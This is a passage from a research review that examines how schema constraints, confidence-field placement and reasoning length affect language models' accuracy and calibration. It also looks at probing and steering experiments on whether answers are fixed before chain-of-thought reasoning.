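Constraints on the reasoning itself have no such guarantee. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half of the time and guesses the other half, and is right 90% of the time with algebra and 30% of the time when guessing. Its overall accuracy is 60%. Preventing guessing raises this to 90%, but preventing algebra lowers it to 30%, because it excludes replies that would have been correct. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect of a practical reasoning constraint is generally unpredictable, because such a constraint usually keeps some good traces and excludes others.

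The experiments tested three kinds of constraint on open-weight models. Format constraints enforce only the layout. Validity constraints also limit the answer, for instance to exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names. The reasoning constraint made the model begin with "Let's think step by step." The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task under format and validity constraints.

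| Model and method | No mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, free reasoning before a JSON answer | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, free reasoning before a JSON answer | 83.3% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning inside JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". When the answer had to have four letters, the model wrote "oyaa". The constraint gives the decoder information about the answer, so it can help only when the developer already knows something about the answer.

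Format constraints made little difference to models that already followed the instructions. The jump of over 60 points for Qwen3.5-9B mostly reflects whether a program could read its replies. The scoring rejected valid JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block, which many programs would unwrap. On GSM8K, only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unmasked JSON replies were readable by this standard. Format and validity constraints raised its accuracy from 0% to 86.7%, but a more tolerant parser might have recovered part of that gain without masking.

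The forced opening changed GSM8K accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. It raised three models' scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest by 1 to 2.5 points but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. That loss is about two of the contest's 30 problems, and scores varied by several points between runs.

Masking also did not remove the loss of accuracy from reasoning inside JSON. With format and validity constraints, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on the last-letter task when its reasoning had to go into a JSON field and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first. This supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that most of the loss comes from the prompt's instructions.

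### Why one Haiku model gave opposite results

Fan reported in *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points on hard mathematics problems when it had to reply in JSON. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. Neither result in the table involves masking.

| | *The Format Tax* | *Capacity, Not Format* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
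| Problems | 500 from MATH-500 | 100 from the hardest level of MATH |
| JSON fields | Reasoning and answer | 25 kinds of field, many repeated for each value or step |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy in JSON | 92.9% | 52.5% |

The problems differ in difficulty, but the free-text scores are too close for this to be the main reason. The schemas differ much more. Fan's 1,774-character instruction requires a difficulty estimate, common pitfalls, a check of every step and an alternative method, among other things. When Fan tried a short schema with only reasoning and answer fields, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same round of tests. It scored 86.0% with a medium schema and 55.3% with the long one.

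The long schema lowered accuracy mostly by using up the reply's token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 100 replies were cut off, and 45 of those were wrong. Accuracy rose to 81.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with 8,192. The two papers' results are therefore fairly consistent when the schema is short or the limit is high.

The remaining gap of 4.7 points may not be due to JSON. When Fan asked Haiku for the same analysis in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%, lower than its JSON score with the largest limit. The extra work of the analysis might account for some of the loss in either format.

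Length limits don't explain every result. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% under the long schema even though none of its replies hit the token limit, and it scored only about 36% with four times as many tokens. Fan attributes this to formatting and reasoning competing for the model's limited capacity, and says a stronger model has capacity to spare. Letting a model reason freely and then write the JSON in the same reply recovered most of the loss. In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7% and Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0%.

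The evidence that stronger models can handle a long schema without losing accuracy is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally scored about the same in JSON as in free text. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's system, but nothing in the study confirms this. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

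A schema that leaves no room for reasoning can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer field and 58.7% when the schema added a reasoning field. Haiku scored 89.7% with the answer-only schema, perhaps because it wrote out its reasoning anyway, as models often do when asked for the answer alone. GPT-4o-mini could not do this when Fan forced it to reply with a function call, a structured request to another program. It wrote only the call's arguments and got 10% of the problems right.

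### Valid but wrong output

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often enforcing a schema turns a visible formatting error into a wrong answer that a program would accept. Three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, did tasks such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. They were either only asked for JSON in the prompt or forced to follow a schema with a single answer field.

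| Share of replies | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct, whether or not valid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

This closely resembles the invented museum example. The share of replies that are both usable and correct hardly changes, while most of the invalid replies become valid but wrong. A developer who tracks only validity would see a large improvement. The effect varied by model. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 points of accuracy, but SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate because it had often failed to produce valid JSON without enforcement.

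Ray's most striking result comes from 200 requests for calendar entries. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid entries every time, whether only the prompt asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema. However, 91.5% of entries were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% under the enforced schema. In 102 of the 104 failures under the schema, the duration was the only mistake. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid entry for 180 minutes.

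Masking alone should not cause such a loss. If the replies were already valid, a mask that removes only invalid ones would not change them. Something else must have differed between the conditions. The prompt may have been different, or the decoder may have enforced a narrower layout than the validity check required. Because the experiment does not identify the cause, it is better evidence that valid replies can contain errors than that masking creates them.

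*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) kept the prompt the same and found that enforcement made much less difference. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON. An order counted as correct only if every item, size, change and dietary restriction matched, so even a missing default size was an error. The last column gives the share of all orders that the model accepted when it should have refused them or asked a question, for example because of an allergy or an item that wasn't on the menu.

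| Model | Correct, prompt only | Correct, schema enforced | Unsafe acceptances, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Every reply under the enforced schema was valid. The only statistically significant change in correct orders was a small gain for Gemma. This fits the proof that masking need not do harm when the prompt stays the same. Enforcement also significantly reduced unsafe acceptances in Llama and Gemma but did not eliminate them.

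The models made mistakes that a schema can't catch. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Qwen3 added cheese sauce for someone who had asked for no dairy, and put avocado in both vegan bowls when the customer wanted it in only one. Li recommends a separate program that checks each order against the menu and the safety rules before the system acts on it, and asks the customer when a check fails.

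### Instructions and reasoning fields inside the schema

A schema can also contain instructions in its field descriptions. Developers often treat these descriptions as documentation, but the model reads them too. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested in August 2026 how much they affect the answer. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four types, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The types had made-up names like "tomil" and "varek", so the models needed the definitions.

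Putting the definitions in the schema instead of the system prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 89.6% to 77.1% and GPT-5.4's (without reasoning) from 91.3% to 80.0%. It made little or no difference for the Claude models and GPT-5.5.

Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and put swapped ones in the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have followed the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, while GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points. A developer who updates a definition in the prompt but forgets the schema could cause errors that no validity check would catch.

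Adding a required reasoning field before the label had a larger effect than moving the definitions. With the definitions in the schema, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 97.9% for GPT-4.1, from 80.0% to 100% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and from 53.8% to 77.5% for Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 81.7% to 99.2% even with its thinking mode set to medium. Without the field, that mode had not helped, since Sonnet scored 82.9% with it off. Perhaps the model generated little reasoning about such short messages until a field required it.

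These gains are large, but the test was small. Lin ran each condition five times on the same 48 messages, so the close agreement between runs does not show that the gains would hold for other messages. Lin also compared having a reasoning field with having none, so the gains may not come entirely from the order.

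## Effects on confidence and calibration

Many output schemas have a field for the model's confidence in its answer. A reasoning procedure can change the reported confidence as well as the answer. A procedure that improves accuracy may also make the model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence on average and is right 70% of the time has a gap of 10 points. Opposite errors cancel out, so a model that is 20 points too confident on half of the questions and 20 points too cautious on the other half has a gap of zero.

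The expected calibration error (ECE) limits this cancelling. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare accuracy with mean confidence in each bin. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. Without the absolute values, the same sum gives the overconfidence gap, apart from its sign. The ECE is therefore at least as large as the absolute value of the gap on the same answers.

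A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

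One number is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 75% and its mean confidence from 70% to 90%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning, case A | With reasoning, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Overconfidence gap | 20 points | 15 points | 15 points |
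| ECE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gap and the ECE improve by the same amount in both cases, but someone who checks every answer with confidence below 80% would catch all of the errors in case B and none in case A. Before the model reasoned, the same rule would have caught all 50 errors per hundred questions. In case A, the model makes half as many errors after reasoning, but the number missed rises from 0 to 25 per hundred questions.

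### Confidence before and after the answer

The position of the confidence field changes what the number can mean. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, Finlay and colleagues define the two estimates as follows:

Confidence before reasoning = P(correct | x)

Confidence after answering = P(correct | x, z, y)

Confidence given before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence given afterward estimates whether this particular answer is right. Suppose a model gets the museum question right in eight runs out of ten. The best estimate it can give before reasoning is 80% on every run. After a run that left out the discount and ended in 60 euros, the ideal estimate would be close to zero, and after a run that ended in 48 it would be close to 100%. Both estimates can be perfectly calibrated, but only the later one can identify the bad run. The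 early one is still useful for deciding whether to try the question or pass it to a stronger model.

Developers can get the wrong kind of confidence estimate by accident. Castillo found that Google's toolkit sorted fields alphabetically. Fields named "answer", "confidence" and "reasoning" would stay in that order, so the model would rate its answer before working through the problem.

Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both estimates. During training, each model made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. The target for the early estimate was the share of those attempts that were right, and the target for the late estimate was 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model lost reward in proportion to the squared distance from the target. This penalty is lowest on average when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that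 chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 0.8 and 0.20 for stating 1.0.

The researchers compared this method, CALIBER, with several others on 1,000 new problems. The two methods in the table that make a single estimate both used the share of successful attempts as their target, so they differ mainly in where the estimate appears. The table gives CALIBER's late estimate.

| Training | 7B, ECE | 7B, AUROC | 30B, ECE | 30B, AUROC |
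|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before reasoning | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after answering | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Moving the single estimate to the end did not lower the ECE, but it made the estimate much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model with an early estimate is close to the constant guess described above. Its ECE is excellent, but its estimate gives almost no information about individual answers. CALIBER did well on both measures, though it left the models slightly less accurate than training for right answers only, by 0.9 points for the 7B model and 1.6 points for the 30B model.

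The 30B model's confidence estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers better when it gave them after answering than before reasoning. Before reasoning, its mean confidence was 93.6% on problems it went on to solve and 91.2% on those it got wrong. After answering, the figures were 86.8% and 64.6%. The 7B model's estimates already differed somewhat before reasoning, at 78.5% and 62.6%, and differed more after answering, at 83.5% and 54.5%.

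Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, which raised the ECE of both models on all three question sets that differed from the training problems. This supports their view that each position needs its own target. But on problems like those used in training, the swapped version of the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE (0.024 compared with 0.028). The 30B results are harder to interpret because the training schedule the paper describes for the swapped version matches the 7B model's but not the 30B model's.

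These results come from specially trained models. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used only prompts, which is closer to what an ordinary user can do. Kale tested seven models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Kale first asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem, telling it not to solve it yet. After the model answered, Kale asked how likely that answer was to be right.

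The later estimate had a lower ECE in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, and a higher AUROC in 20. Most changes were small. For GPT-5.4 on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in AUROC, from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, but its AUROC on logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Its ECE on factual questions was already low and rose from 0.07 to 0.08.

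The ECE values are a weak guide to everyday use, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. A strong model gets nearly all grade-school problems right, so it looks more overconfident than it normally would on a set where at least 35% of its answers are wrong. This matters less for comparing the two positions, because the questions were the same. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, which could explain some of the difference. Only the early prompt included an instruction to consider the number of steps and the ways the model might fail.

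Experiments on models' internal activations suggest why a finished answer helps. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering activations just after the answer substantially changed the confidence the model later stated, while altering them just before the answer had no detectable effect. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the completed answer fits the question, rather than deriving its confidence from the probabilities that produced the answer.

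A confidence field placed before the answer can affect the answer, as any earlier text can. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models to state their confidence and tried both positions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When the confidence came before the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell below that of the untrained model, and the drop was sharp unless training also kept the reasoning close to the model's original style. When the confidence came after the answer, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

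Jang and colleagues trained the late estimate on the share of ten attempts that were right, the target that Finlay and colleagues recommend for the early estimate. The large improvement suggests that a mismatched target can still work well. For a developer who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, it is safer to ask for the estimate after the answer, when it cannot affect the reasoning.

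### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Every model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

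The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 settings. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, and a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning had an ECE of 0.042. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. The ordinary Qwen model placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. On a second factual test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but still had the lower ECE, 0.209 compared with 0.246.

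The results for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six question sets, probably because of a copying error. Reliable results would have been especially useful here because the comparison switched thinking mode on and off in a single model. Leaving out Qwen3 reduces the count to 27 of 30 settings, so the overall pattern does not depend on it.

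Yoon and colleagues also tested whether calibration improves while the model reasons. They cut each reasoning trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and made the model answer and state its confidence at each point. In the reasoning models, calibration mostly improved steadily as more of the trace was included. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend, and in some cases their calibration worsened.

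To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the traces of the R1-trained Qwen model and had it answer again. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either phrases that express doubt, such as "maybe", or passages in which the model explores other answers and backtracks. In another condition, they left out the part about confidence.

| Trace | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | Second factual test, ECE |
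|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| No phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning at all | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives increased expected calibration error (ECE) the most, though accuracy hardly changed. The edited trace contained only the steps that supported the final answer, so the model judged its answer after reading only the case for it. Removing the phrases of doubt made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it gave 95% confidence to most of its right answers and 65% to most of its wrong ones.

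A template that leads straight from facts to a conclusion, with no line for a competing answer, could produce the kind of one-sided text that made the model in the ablation overconfident. Fact-and-reflection prompting, which improved calibration, includes a step for doubts. The ablation does not prove that templates have this effect, because GPT-4.1 edited traces that the model had written freely, and the edited traces may not have resembled anything the model would write itself.

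Ordinary models also became better calibrated when given examples to imitate. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of the R1-trained model's reasoning in the prompt, the ECE of GLM-4 fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on the second factual test. The ECE of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 fell by only 0.02 to 0.05, and both models lost about 2 to 3 points of accuracy on at least one test. The improvement therefore requires examples of a particular kind of reasoning, but not special training. The ordinary models had already been told to reason step by step about the question and their confidence, and those instructions alone had not produced the improvement.

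### Evidence that longer reasoning causes overconfidence

More reasoning does not always improve calibration further. When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to a trace to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve. Other researchers report that it gets worse.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models had to guess whether the scientists who wrote the reports had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence. In a second test, the models had to say how strongly experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified various substances and exposures as causes of cancer.

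With no thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly guessed the confidence level experts had assigned to 41.7% of 300 climate statements. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain was only ten statements and could easily be due to chance. The model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On the cancer test, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

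This result suggests that thinking led the model to overstate the strength of scientific evidence. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could guess the label "very high" while being only 40% sure that the label was right. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as showing that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration in general.

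Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning, because web search raised the best accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. However, the climate reports are public and print the expert label right after each statement, so a model with search may have found the label itself.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about their own answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning on five question sets. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for hard-to-recall facts, accuracy rose slightly but the ECE rose much more.

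The paper nevertheless says that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. It bases this partly on an analysis of questions that a model got wrong at all three levels, where the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero in every bin, so the ECE equals the mean confidence, and any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. On questions that a model always gets right, the ECE is 1 minus the mean confidence, so the same rise would count as an improvement.

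The finding still matters to users because it means some wrong answers come with more confidence after longer reasoning, as in case A of the invented example. But it cannot show that calibration worsens overall, and the averages from the same experiment suggest the opposite.

Mei and colleagues also found that four reasoning models had about the same accuracy and calibration whether the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence at each step, five ranked guesses, or just an answer and a confidence. This is consistent with the small accuracy gains from reasoning instructions in models that already reason.

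A second pass had larger effects. The researchers gave the first trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, then rate its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A request to reconsider that didn't mention flaws slightly raised the average ECE. As in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, looking for reasons against the answer seems to matter more than the amount of text.

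### A predicted U-shape that the data do not show

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest how reasoning could cause overconfidence. In their account, a model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens, and each later step is more likely to support that hypothesis than to contradict it. The argument becomes more coherent as it grows, and the model treats this coherence as evidence that the hypothesis is correct. They predict that as reasoning gets longer, expected calibration error (ECE) should first fall as the model corrects simple mistakes, then rise as it becomes committed to its initial hypothesis.

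They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, three times each, with four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

As the amount of reasoning increases, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises and then falls, and it is lowest with the most reasoning. This is the opposite of the predicted shape, but the paper calls the results partly consistent with its theory because the ECE does not change in only one direction. The researchers tested the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning, so its results can't show how ECE changes with more reasoning.

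A more basic problem is that the ECE is smaller than the gap in every row of this table, which is impossible if both are calculated on the same answers. With heavy reasoning, the gap is 0.245, so the ECE must be at least 0.245, but the table gives 0.015. Averaging over the three repetitions doesn't explain this, because the ECE must be at least as large as the gap in each repetition. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets describe different answers.

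A programming error could explain the disagreement between the ECE and the gap. If the top bin excluded 1.0, the ECE calculation would leave out every answer with a stated confidence of exactly 1.0. All 11 of the confident mistakes listed in the paper had that confidence, so the ECE would omit the largest errors. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the gap is the more trustworthy column.

If the gap is right, the main result contradicts the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence. Adding the gap to the accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 95% without reasoning and 98% with heavy reasoning. Confidence barely changed while accuracy rose by 28 points, so the gap halved. This result is also uncertain because only 42% of the study's replies had a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that models may have left out a number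 more often when their confidence was low, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues measured judgements about scientific evidence, and the most negative result from Mei and colleagues covers only questions the model always got wrong. Neither conflicts with Yoon and colleagues' finding that models that reason have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) across all their answers.

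The amount of reasoning may explain more of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, whereas Mei and colleagues compared less reasoning with more. Both could be right if the first stretch of reasoning brings most of the benefit. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's overestimates grew within the first 400 tokens and Llama's gap was smallest with the longest reasoning.

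The type of question probably matters too. A model can check a calculation by doing it another way, but it can't work out an obscure date that it never learned. Thinking longer about the date may add supporting text but no new evidence, which would fit the results on GPQA and SimpleQA. The TriviaQA results fit this explanation less well, because calibration improved although accuracy hardly did. This may be because comparing a familiar fact with alternatives helps a model recognise it more securely, while on SimpleQA the model often has nothing reliable to compare.

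Most of these experiments also change the answer and the confidence together, which makes the effect on confidence hard to isolate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that stated confidence depends on the prompt, the response scale and which answer the model is rating, and that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer as well. A cleaner test would fix the question and the answer, vary only the reasoning before the confidence field, and report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The edited traces come closest, because accuracy stayed within about a point of the original while the ECE on TriviaQA nearly quadrupled.

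## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Reasoning can be post-hoc even when it comes before the answer. Before the model writes a word, it has run the whole question through every layer. If that is enough to work out an answer, the answer may already be present in the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. Every later token can draw on those activations, so the model could write four reasoning steps and still take its answer from what it computed while reading the question.

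Researchers use probes to look for such early answers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but researchers need separate tests to show that the model uses this information or that the reasoning can no longer change the answer.

### Predicting the answer in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran all of these tests on the same five models, which came from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of three objects.

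Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but consider an example with two. If the "yes" average were (3, 1) and the "no" average (1, 1), w would be (2, 0), and a larger first number would indicate "yes". The researchers scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activations and w. In this example, the "yes" average scores 0.95 and the "no" average 0.71.

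They summarized the results with the AUC, another name for the AUROC used for calibration. Here it measures how well the scores separate the questions the model answers "yes" from those it answers "no", and 0.5 is again no better than chance. The table shows the AUC for each task and the results of two tests in which the researchers tampered with the reasoning. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the five models.

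| Task | Mean accuracy gain from reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning deleted | Answers changed, wrong reasoning substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

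On anachronisms and social judgement, the probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, including when that answer was wrong. Gemma 2 2B got only 77.2% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe's AUC was 0.997, higher than a probe that tracked only the correct answer could have reached.

The AUC was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most on average. That would fit with models working out those answers as they wrote the reasoning, but individual models did not follow the pattern. On this task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the reasoning determines the answer or that the model answers inconsistently.

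### Deleting and replacing the reasoning

For each combination of model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models usually didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answers.

The researchers then had GPT-5 make small edits to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly and reasoning had barely improved them. A model can therefore have an answer early and still change it when the reasoning points to a different one. So if editing the reasoning, including a structured record, changes the answer, that does not show that the model needed the original reasoning.

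The deletion test also has problems. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logic with reasoning and 72.4% without it, so at least 13% of the questions it got right with reasoning should have gone wrong without it. Yet deleting the reasoning changed none of its 50 answers. One likely cause is that the worked examples in the prompt kept their reasoning in the deletion test but not in the test of accuracy without reasoning. By contrast, deletion changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers on sport, although the model scored 77.8% when asked for the answer alone. The ellipsis itself may have caused some of these changes.

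### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations x while the model was writing:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers started with questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps. For comparison, they also pushed it with equal strength in random directions at right angles to w.

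Pushing along w changed more answers than random pushes did in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes changed fewer of these larger models' answers. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if they disrupted a model so much that it could only guess between two options.

This is good evidence that w has some influence on the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model normally settles its answer before reasoning. The researchers kept pushing until the reply was complete, so part of the effect may come from making "yes" or "no" more likely when the model writes its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push just before the final phrase.

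The steered replies show how a model can reason towards an imposed answer. In one, the model invented a supporting premise, defending an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi by stating that he is a basketball player. In another, it contradicted its own true premises. It correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

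Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises show the model can still reason, since it has to pick falsehoods that fit the answer. But such replies were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered replies, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as having false premises that led to the conclusion, 40 as having true premises that did not, 108 as having both faults, and 5 as sound. When it graded the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The replies with both faults, more than half of the sample, were incoherent, and such replies became more common as the steering got stronger. The experiment shows that models can rationalise an answer forced on them, but not how often they do so without steering.

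### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues found much weaker effects in GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC was considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering along w changed hardly more answers than steering in random directions. The researchers suggest that such models depend more on what they write. This is plausible, but they tested only one such model, and a different way of steering might have worked better.

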